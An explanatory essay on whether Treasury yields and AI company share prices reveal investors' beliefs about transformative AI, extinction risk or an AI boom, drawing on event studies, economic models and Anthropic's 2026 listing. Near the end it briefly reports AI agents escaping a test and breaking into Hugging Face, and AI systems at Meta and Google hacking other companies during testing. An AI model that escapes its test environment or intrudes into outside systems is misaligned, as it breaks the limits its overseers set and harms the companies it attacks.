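AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects a catastrophe or a boom, because companies borrow to build data centers. Mint reports nearly $1.7 trillion of new corporate debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than in the same period of 2025, and says large companies' AI bonds compete with Treasuries for buyers. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that data-center investment pushes rates up but that weaker housing investment has offset this for now.

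Expectations of an ordinary boom would also raise rates. In May, Austan Goolsbee, the head of the Chicago Fed, compared 2026 with the 1990s, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). Few people had noticed the productivity surge in 1995, but by 1999 everyone expected it to continue. Goolsbee argued that if 2026 resembles 1999, the Fed should be readier to raise rates. The ten-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, so optimism about an ordinary new technology has already produced yields well above today's 2.78%.

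The yield can still rule out widespread confidence that transformative AI is near. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for influential forecasts of AI progress, estimated in 2022 that there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. A model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which leaves out extinction, puts the 30-year real rate at 7.21% if everyone holds beliefs close to hers, compared with about 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. Adding that 4.4-point difference to even the 0.7% yield of the 2010s would give a yield above 5%. So the typical bond investor doesn't seem to share her forecast, unless something keeps bond prices from reflecting what investors believe.

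### Nobody gets rich by correcting this price

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, and everyone else thinks there is none. She borrows a 30-year bond and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. If other investors come to share her view next month, the bond's price falls by 20% and she makes 20 cents for every dollar of bonds she sold. If they never do, she has to keep paying the bond's interest to the lender, and she makes no profit even if extinction happens.

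A trader who bets on an AI catastrophe can profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. A trader who expects a boom also needs others to change their minds early, because winnings that arrived during the boom would come when she and everyone else hardly needed them. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong, "easily $1 trillion" was available to investors in Treasury bonds alone. Traders can collect that money only if the rest of the market recognizes its mistake well before the catastrophe or boom arrives.

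Pessimists could instead borrow money and spend it now, but they would have to borrow an enormous amount to affect interest rates. If a million households each borrowed an extra $50,000, the total would be $50 billion, less than the US government sells in long-term bonds in three weeks. Many of those bonds go to pension funds and insurers, which hold them to match payments they have promised to make decades from now. A pension manager who privately expected extinction would still have to match those payments, and would be more likely to lose her job for failing to do so than for ignoring AI.

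The Cuban missile crisis is a hard precedent to interpret. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Burdekin and Siklos, who collected daily share prices from the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw very little risk of the crisis leading to the use of nuclear weapons. That may be right, but investors may also have been frightened and seen no point in selling their shares for cash that a nuclear war would make worthless.

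This objection is a good reason to expect interest rates to lag behind informed opinion, but a weaker reason to expect them not to react at all. Large investors who became convinced that a catastrophe was coming would stop buying 30-year bonds whether or not doing so was profitable. Bond prices can therefore be wrong for a long time if only a minority expects a catastrophe, but they should be less wrong once most wealthy people expect one.

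### When fear of AI lowers interest rates

Chow and colleagues' argument is about extinction, but the risk of a catastrophe that people survive would lower interest rates instead of raising them. Suppose there is a 10% chance over ten years of an AI disaster that halves everyone's spending. With γ equal to 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors, so people would save to prepare for it, and the ten-year real rate would fall by 0.95 percentage points. An additional 10% chance of extinction would exactly cancel this fall, so the rate would be the same as if AI were harmless, despite a 20% chance of catastrophe.

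The same logic applies to people who fear for their jobs. Suppose a worker thinks AI has an 80% chance of tripling her income over ten years and a 20% chance of halving it. On average, she expects to be two and a half times as rich. But if γ is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to her in the bad case as it is today, and a ninth as much in the good case. She therefore wants safe savings and would accept a real rate of 2.2%, compared with 5.0% if she expected ordinary growth of 2% a year.

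Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the optimism of the rich should affect prices more than the fears of workers who own few bonds. This is plausible if the rich expect to get richer in nearly every future, but less so for those whose wealth is in shares that AI might make worthless.

Maresca has built two models of these effects, and their results conflict. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where AI replaces all human workers when it arrives, and their wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment, so households compete to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds don't count towards the share, so a borrower has to offer a very high rate to persuade anyone to hold bonds instead of capital.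 The table gives the real rates in the first year.

| Whose forecast of AI's arrival households believe | How the former wages are shared out | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | Unaffected by wealth | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus forecasters' | Unaffected by wealth | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus forecasters' | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

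In this model, rates rise even though people save more, whereas Chow and colleagues expect rates to rise because people save less. Every household saves equally, so none gains on the others, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to compete. Maresca admits that the predicted saving, about 80% of output at the start, is extreme. The model is more useful for showing that competition could raise interest rates than for estimating by how much.

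A year later, Maresca's newer paper reached the opposite result. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, describes an economy in which households differ from one another and AI can automate most human labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very fast. Maresca concludes that people should be careful about using long-term yields to forecast transformative AI.

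PIMCO, one of the largest bond managers, argues in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* that AI may lower interest rates for years by increasing demand for safe assets. It cites how yields have moved around the release of new AI models as evidence.

The models disagree more about how the boom would affect interest rates than about how extinction would. The boom's effect depends on who gets the money and how risky their share is, which no one can observe in advance. The prospect of extinction raises rates in all the models that Chow and colleagues review, because extinction would take everyone's share at once. But investors who fear extinction from AI presumably also fear lesser disasters and unemployment, and bond prices reflect all of these fears together.

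### Do people save less when they fear the end?

Even the extinction half of the argument assumes that frightened people save less. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War. Joel Slemrod, an American economist, compared the private saving rate in the United States with opinion polls on the risk of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to destruction. In a study published in 1990 he compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found that nations whose citizens were more afraid of nuclear war tended to save less. In 1993 he and the political scientist Bruce Russett reported on a survey of 431 Americans, in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. (Chow and colleagues' paper gives the opposite direction for the survey, apparently by mistake, since their forum post has it the right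 way round and the title of the 1993 article links diminished expectations of war to increased saving.)

The results of these studies fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it, and none of the studies measured interest rates. The sample of nineteen countries is small, and the countries differed in their pensions, taxes and average age, all of which affect saving. Fear of war rose and fell only a few times during the Cold War, while inflation and tax rules were changing too. In the survey, a cheerful person might both save more and worry less about war, without either causing the other. Many people also expected to survive a nuclear war, and some of them would have wanted savings for afterward.

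Research on personal risks of death is more convincing. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives, and those who lived where it became available earlier saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, researchers gave people accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated, and recipients invested more in crops and livestock. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

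Chow and colleagues consider this the best evidence available, though they note that one person's saving needn't affect the interest rate for everybody. The risk of extinction could affect saving more or less than the risk of personal death. People who expect to die young may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that motive too, so it might reduce saving more. But people who carry the Huntington's gene have a test result, whereas people who tell a pollster that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may not believe it strongly enough to change their pension contributions. A study that recorded the same households' opinions of AI and their savings over several years could separate the effects of fear and temperament, which a single survey like Slemrod and Russett's can't do.

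## How do bond yields move on AI news?

Interest rates depend on government borrowing, oil prices and much else, so economists can learn little about AI from the level of rates alone. They can learn more from how yields change when investors hear news about AI. An event study measures how a price changed around each date when a certain kind of news came out, then averages the changes. Other news also moves the price around those dates, but its effects should mostly cancel out in the average if its timing is unrelated to the AI news.

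Averaging yield changes across AI events removes more of the random movement when there are more events and the window around each one is shorter. Suppose a yield moves up or down at random by about six basis points a day. Over 30 trading days these movements typically add up to about 33 basis points, which would hide any plausible effect of one AI model. Averaging 30 separate events reduces this noise to about six basis points, or about 8.5 if the window is 60 days long. A longer window catches slower reactions but includes more unrelated news.

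### Thirty model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They look at US government bonds because the payments are fixed, so a change in a bond's price mostly reflects how much investors value a future dollar. Share prices also move with expected profits.

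The study's main window runs from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, about six weeks on each side. It starts early because outsiders sometimes see a model before the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

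The windows often overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so August 8 was three trading days after the first release and one trading day after the second. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that treats the change in yields on August 8 as the sum of a typical "day three" effect, a typical "day one" effect and noise. They then add up the estimated effects for all the days in the window to get the total change. This works well only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together.

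A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the falls. It draws random dates 5,000 times, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and repeats the calculation each time. If the real fall is larger than 98% of the random results, the two-sided p-value is 0.04. This test assumes that releases are scattered randomly within each year, which would be wrong if labs hurry to answer one another's models. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the record of yields forward and backward by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave in much the same way throughout. It leaves out the eight releases after July 7, 2025, because it needs 199 trading days of later data.

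### Good news and bad news

To separate AI releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi use a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive, which more than 1,900 people have answered. The median forecast moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. They call the 17 good news, meaning only that AI seemed to be advancing faster.

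The table gives the p-values after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Researchers usually look for values below 0.05.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

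Yields fell mostly around good news, and the evidence for these falls is fairly strong in the shorter window. Over the full 30 days on each side of a release, the result for all releases could easily be chance. Ten-year inflation-protected yields also tended to fall further when the forecast moved earlier by more. The rank correlation was 0.61 in the shorter window, but only 0.22 and not significant in the longer one.

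Yields didn't rise after bad news, though one would expect them to if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But the forecast had passed 95% by the fall of 2023 and could hardly rise further, so this comparison depends on a few early releases.

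### From basis points to beliefs

These falls are surprising because faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both raise rates in the interest-rate equation. To translate the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates, the rates investors can lock in today for lending that starts at a later date. They look at lending that starts ten years from now, since AI may take a while to affect the economy. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points more than they did around the average date. With γ, the dislike of uneven spending, equal to 2, the equation gives

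−0.098 = change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × change in expected yearly growth

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Many combinations fit because one equation can't determine two unknowns. The first two rows of the table are Andrews and Farboodi's estimates, and the others follow from the same equation.

| Change in expected yearly growth (percentage points) | Change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome (percentage points) |
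|---|---|
| −0.049 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.098 |
| +0.1 | −0.298 |
| −0.1 | +0.102 |

Yields may have fallen because investors became gloomier about growth, less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance. They could also have fallen by the same amount if each release had made extinction seem more likely and growth seem slower, which is the biggest problem for anyone using yields to measure catastrophe risk. More uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but it would lower the longest-term rates most, and Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

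The estimates also measure changes in probability, not its level. A fall of 0.098 percentage points could take the yearly chance of an extreme outcome from 5% to 4.902%, or from 0.2% to 0.102%. As a rough check on the second row, the falls across all 30 releases add up to 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors in late 2022 would have had to expect at least a 2.9% chance of an extreme outcome in every year after the first ten. That alone would have added about two points to the 30-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the time. Either the chance rose again between releases or this reading is wrong. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

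They also found a way to test for changes in extinction risk, by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if the chance of extinction before they matured fell from 10% to 5%, both prices would rise by 5.6% and the ratio between them would not change. But ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones at maturities of about nine years and longer. So something besides extinction risk changed, probably expected inflation. The test doesn't show what lowered the inflation-protected yields.

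### Could faster AI progress lower yields?

Other economists have proposed reasons why investors might welcome a new AI model and still accept a lower yield. In Maresca's 2026 economic model, AI moves wealth toward people who own shares and other risky assets, so the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. If they expected their spending to fall by 5% over ten years, an extra dollar would be worth about 11% more to them at the end of the decade (with γ equal to 2), so they would accept a yield about one percentage point lower than if they expected their spending to stay the same.

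Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble*, describes a glut of savings. AI takes over tasks that workers did, so more income goes to owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. In his model the interest rate settles at

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then grows by half, the rate falls to 1.6%. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't need bond buyers to expect lower spending.

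AI might also make the government's debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and that yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in. The fall of nine basis points they measure around AI releases would therefore need only about 0.013 points of extra growth. Congress might undo the benefit by using the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

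If this were the main cause, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in its price. That isn't conclusive, because a government that borrows in its own currency can also shrink its debts through inflation, which this insurance doesn't cover. But inflation can't explain why inflation-protected yields fell too.

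### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) found that 30-year yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed model releases, which is harder to explain. The paper added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, to Andrews and Farboodi's mostly proprietary list. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 after it, yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points, while around open releases they rose by 11 to 15. Across all 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed, the average effect was close to zero.

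The rise in yields after open releases is the less certain part of the result. Its p-values range from 0.04 to 0.08, and when Björkegren used medians instead of a regression, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce. The gap between open and closed releases is more robust, and it doesn't seem to come from the models' quality or, among open models, from whether a Chinese lab made them.

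Björkegren suggests that open models might lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push rates up. Investors may also expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or the dates may coincide with other market movements by chance. The simple conclusion that progress in AI lowers yields looks doubtful if similar technology has opposite effects depending on its license.

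His results also conflict with the finding that yields react differently to good and bad news. When he sorted all his releases by whether the Metaculus forecast had moved earlier or later, he found no meaningful difference in yields. Opposite reactions to open and closed models could have canceled out in that test. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which make open models, yields still fell around good news, though the evidence was weaker.

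### Few events, leaks and other news

Thirty events is a small sample, and their windows leave few other days for comparison. Each window covers 61 trading days, so their lengths add up to about 1,830 days in a period of only about 800. On average, each day falls in more than two windows.

Other news could therefore produce the pattern. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the joint release date of GPT-4 and Claude 1 in March 2023, and investors rushed into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi recalculated their results, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three release dates in turn. Yields still fell around good news, but some results lost statistical significance. They also controlled for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news, and replaced the random dates with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.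 The falls remained significant for long maturities. A single coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these controls can't cover everything that moves the bond market.

Leaks also make the effect hard to measure. If yields start falling before a release, the cause could be a leak or unrelated news. Information that leaks before the window opens would make the measured effect too small. A narrow window reduces the risk of picking up other news, and it seems to work for shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that in the three trading days around 29 major releases, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1%. For bonds, Björkegren found a smaller gap between open and closed releases when he used only five days on each side of a release.

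The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper differed in several ways:

- It covered 2023 and 2024 only and included DeepSeek, with 15 release dates in the main sample.
- It used the median change over 15 trading days on each side, with no split between good and bad news.
- It put the fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 0.208 points per release, or the fall in expected growth at 0.104 points with γ equal to 2. Both are about twice the 2026 estimates.

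The list of dates also changed. The 2025 version put the release of xAI's Grok 1.5 on March 28, 2024, and the 2026 version puts it on May 15. Neither date is unreasonable, but the seven-week difference moves the whole window.

The earlier version also reported a result that surprised its authors. If releases bring important news, yields should move more than usual around them, in either direction. The moves were no larger than those around random dates, but they were more consistently downward. This is easier to reconcile with coincidence, or with many small revisions to investors' expectations about humanity's future, than with sudden large ones.

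### The credit scare of October 2026

Bad news about AI can lower Treasury yields too. In mid-October 2026, as credit default swap spreads on AI companies set records, CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar. On October 15 the ten-year Treasury yield dropped nine basis points to 5.10%, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected. Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts because the AI boom might slow (Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*).

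The yield fell by about 17 basis points that week, while the Nasdaq 100 lost 5.5%. According to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026), yields and the index had last both fallen that much in one week during the tariff turmoil of April 2025. Investors were moving money out of AI companies' bonds and into Treasuries. They also expected AI companies to sell fewer new bonds, which would leave more buyers for government debt. Traders who had bet on falling Treasury prices had to buy bonds to close their positions, which raised prices further regardless of anyone's views on AI.

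On October 22, yields fell by as much as 20 basis points, and the ten-year yield dropped below 5%. The Straits Times' *Treasuries surge as worldwide worries spark rush to safety* reports that AI shares were falling again, but also that France was in financial trouble and attacks in Saudi Arabia had raised fears about oil supplies. An event study that counted this day as AI news would have attributed the combined effect of all three to AI.

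The ten-year yield ended October at 4.93%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Weekly Spread*, but was back above 5% by early December. A strategist at the bank ING, quoted in Mint's *Bonds are plowing past inflation risks as AI trade weakens*, had said in October that he didn't think the fall would last.

A fall in yields after bad financial news fits the interest-rate equation, since weaker growth lowers rates. It could also fit a lower risk of extinction, if investors thought a funding crisis would delay dangerous AI. But yields seem to fall both when AI looks more capable and when AI companies look less profitable, so the direction of a move isn't enough to tell whether investors have become more or less worried about AI itself.

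### Falling around releases, rising overall

Long-term yields fell around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, yet they rose a good deal between late 2022 and 2026. Both can be true because many forces that raise yields work gradually and aren't tied to a release. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put AI companies' investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, with close to $1 trillion expected in 2027. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) explain in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* that the companies' bonds add to the long-term debt the market must absorb, as do private lenders who swap their floating-rate loans for fixed payments. Horwich notes that rising share prices also push rates up, because people who feel richer spend more.

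In Caballero's model, the two movements are parts of one process. The interest rate rises while companies compete for money to build AI systems, and it ends up lower once the systems exist and their owners have more to save. A 30-year bond covers both periods, so its yield could rise on news of more borrowing and fall on news that the technology works.

The size of the falls is harder to reconcile with the overall change in yields. If the 0.098-point fall had lasted after each of the 30 releases, the releases would have lowered long-term real rates by 2.9 points in total. But the 30-year real yield rose by about 1.3 points between December 2022 and May 2026, so other factors would have had to raise it by roughly four points. Björkegren raises the same puzzle about the 2025 version, whose estimates imply that the 2023 and 2024 releases lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 points. He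 answers that the total is much smaller when open models are included.

The effect of each release may also fade. If yields dip by ten basis points around a release and recover within a few months, an event study will find the dip even if yields rise steadily over the years. A dip that fades would more likely reflect a temporary rush to buy bonds than a lasting change in what investors expect of the 2040s. Researchers could check by following yields for longer after each release, but in 2025 the four labs released a major model about every three weeks, so several more would come out before the effect of the first could fade.

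## Do AI companies' share prices include the risk of catastrophe?

Bond yields respond to almost everything that affects the economy, whereas a share in an AI company is a claim on that company alone. If investors feared that the company's systems would cause a disaster, they might pay less for its shares.

A share price is an average of what the share would be worth in each possible future, weighted by the probability of that future and by how much a dollar matters in it. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of being worth $2 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth nothing, because its AI causes a disaster and it loses everything in lawsuits from the victims. If we ignore interest and differences in how much a dollar matters, the company is worth $1.8 trillion today.

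Shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so the company is worth $1.8 trillion whether the disaster would do $3 trillion of damage or $300 trillion. Suppose the company could instead develop its systems more slowly, with no risk of disaster, and be worth $1.7 trillion. The faster plan makes shareholders $100 billion better off, but if the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, it costs other people $1 trillion on average, less whatever they recover in court. A company's shares can therefore rise because it has chosen a more dangerous plan.

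### Why extinction cancels out

A disaster that ruins one company lowers the price of its shares compared with other assets. Extinction would make every asset worthless at once, which is why Andrews and Farboodi could compare two kinds of Treasury bond without extinction risk affecting the ratio of their prices. The same reasoning applies to shares. If A and B are the payoffs of two assets on the same date, then

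price of A / price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] / E[M × B | M > 0]

The averages on the right cover only futures in which M, the value of a dollar, is above zero. Each price is the probability of such a future multiplied by the M-weighted average payoff in those futures. That probability appears in both prices, so it cancels.

Suppose that, if humanity survives the next year, an AI company's share will be worth $100 on average and a government bond will pay $100. If interest rates are zero, investors are indifferent to risk, and nobody expects extinction, each costs $100 today. If everyone comes to believe there is a 20% chance of extinction within the year, both prices fall to $80, and one share still buys one bond. The newsletter thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic, whose shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

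The fall in both share and bond prices is a rise in interest rates, so share prices provide no evidence about extinction beyond what bond prices do. Share prices are also harder to interpret because they change with expected profits.

If the 20% were instead the chance that lawsuits bankrupt the developer, the share would cost $80 and the bond would still cost $100. Share prices can reflect this kind of disaster, along with every other reason the company might fail.

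### Shares as insurance against AI

Fear of AI might even raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI.

In the model, a typical household trades listed shares, while a separate group owns private AI capital that the household can't buy, such as founders' stakes. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so its own spending falls by a quarter. With a risk aversion of 4, the household then values an extra dollar about three times as much. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household has the greatest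 need for money.

In some singularities everyone dies instead, and shares pay nothing. The table gives Chen's price-dividend ratios (a share's price divided by its yearly dividend).

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, one in five singularities kills everyone | Other shares, one in five singularities kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
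| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Extinction risk lowers that to 1.7 times, because investors care only about futures they survive. If singularities often kill everyone, fewer of those futures include one, so AI shares are worth less as insurance against it.

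An observer couldn't estimate extinction risk from the price gap between AI shares and others. AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others when the extinction risk is 0.2% a year, and also when the chance of a singularity is 0.8% and no singularity causes extinction.

The premium also depends on assuming that typical investors end up poorer. If the household's spending were the same after a singularity as before, AI shares would cost only about 1.2 times as much as others at a 1% chance of one, because their dividends would still grow faster. As evidence, the paper cites the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster earnings growth explains part of this, according to the paper.

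AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost all of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a page-and-a-half outline and a set of automated tests. In a preface he wrote himself, he admits that one of the paper's three propositions is incorrect as written. The proposition is that a sufficiently risk-averse household would choose to block AI development even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Chen blames himself for not telling the agents to leave extinction out of that part, and says the agents assigned to check for errors missed the mistake. The model also assigns extinction a value of zero and every level of spending a negative value, which makes dying better than living. Neither problem affects the table, whose figures follow from the pricing equations.

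### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's flotation on November 19, 2026 let ordinary investors buy one of the private stakes that Chen's household can't trade, though the company sold only about 5% of its shares. The flotation also created a daily share price for a company that openly warns about catastrophe.

Anthropic's filing to go public devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its own filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

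The page count is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. They do so partly because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Many of the 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff and finding enough computing power. In thezvi's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

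Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which were priced at $83, above the initial range, and closed at $97.17 on a day when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 2%. The closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Buyers did not necessarily think a catastrophe was unlikely. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety teams, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). An investor who believed Hubinger could still have bought the shares, because she had to put her savings somewhere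 and extinction would make bonds just as worthless.

That same month, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* quoted investors and analysts on the subject. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked if investors care about an AI apocalypse, and said it doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

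These are a handful of interviews, and people may avoid a subject that sounds odd in a business meeting. But if the ratio argument is right, sensible investors would give these answers even if they privately took extinction seriously. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said talk of extinction could cost shareholders money if the White House responded by taking a stake in the company.

### How large is one percentage point?

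If investors learn something that adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that wipes out Anthropic's shareholders, the company's value should fall by about 1%, or $17.5 billion (97 cents a share). If the disaster would also cause a slump in which a dollar is worth twice as much to investors, the fall should be about 2%.

Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% on November 23, when most AI shares rose, and another 6.6% the next day, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). They then rose from a low of $73.85 to just over $121 by December 3 (finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026)). A one-percentage-point change in the risk of ruin would be too small to detect among moves this large.

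An analyst would have to average over many events to measure a small effect. If the shares typically move by 6% a day, measuring a 1% effect with a standard error of half a point would take 144 similar shocks. Subtracting the market's overall move would reduce that number but wouldn't solve the problem Singh describes, because news that AI is dangerous may also be news that customers will buy more of it.

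The level of the share price is no more helpful than its changes. If Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion without any risk of ruin, a value of $1.75 trillion implies a 12.5% chance of total loss. If it would be worth $1.8 trillion without that risk, the chance is under 3%. The shares sold for roughly 40 times the past year's sales, according to *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (The News International, 2026), so their value depends mostly on future growth, and nobody can estimate that value to within 10%.

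Options are more promising. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Suppose a put that lets its owner sell an Anthropic share for $20 at any time in the next year costs 50 cents. If the shares became worthless, the put would pay $20, so the risk-neutral chance of total collapse within the year is at most 2.5%. Like the spread on a default swap, the price of the put sets only an upper limit on the risk from AI.

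### Three shocks in 2026

Anthropic had no share price when the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, late on Friday, June 12, 2026. The company had filed confidentially to go public but hadn't yet listed, as Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* (2026) explains. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* found small investors still looking forward to the listing, but their comments can't show how much value the order destroyed.

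Investors appear to have cared more about profits than about OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Neither company has listed shares, so any reaction would have to appear in the rest of the market. On July 22 the S&P 500 fell 0.14% and the Nasdaq 0.57%, while an index of chip companies rose 0.4%. The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* attributed the day's moves to company results and oil prices. On July 7, the Nasdaq had fallen 1.2% and the chipmaker AMD 6.5%, mainly because investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost (AP's *AI stocks sink and drag markets lower worldwide*).

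The September debate about extinction had no obvious effect on share prices either, and Nvidia's shares peaked the following month. Investors may have dismissed the warnings, or they may have believed them but, as the ratio argument implies, had no reason to sell one share and buy another.

Disclosures by listed companies make better tests. According to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta said on August 5 that its AI had hacked another company during testing. Google reported on September 18, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Investors didn't know about the Google incidents for four months, so they couldn't have priced them in. Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious setback in AI might barely move their shares.

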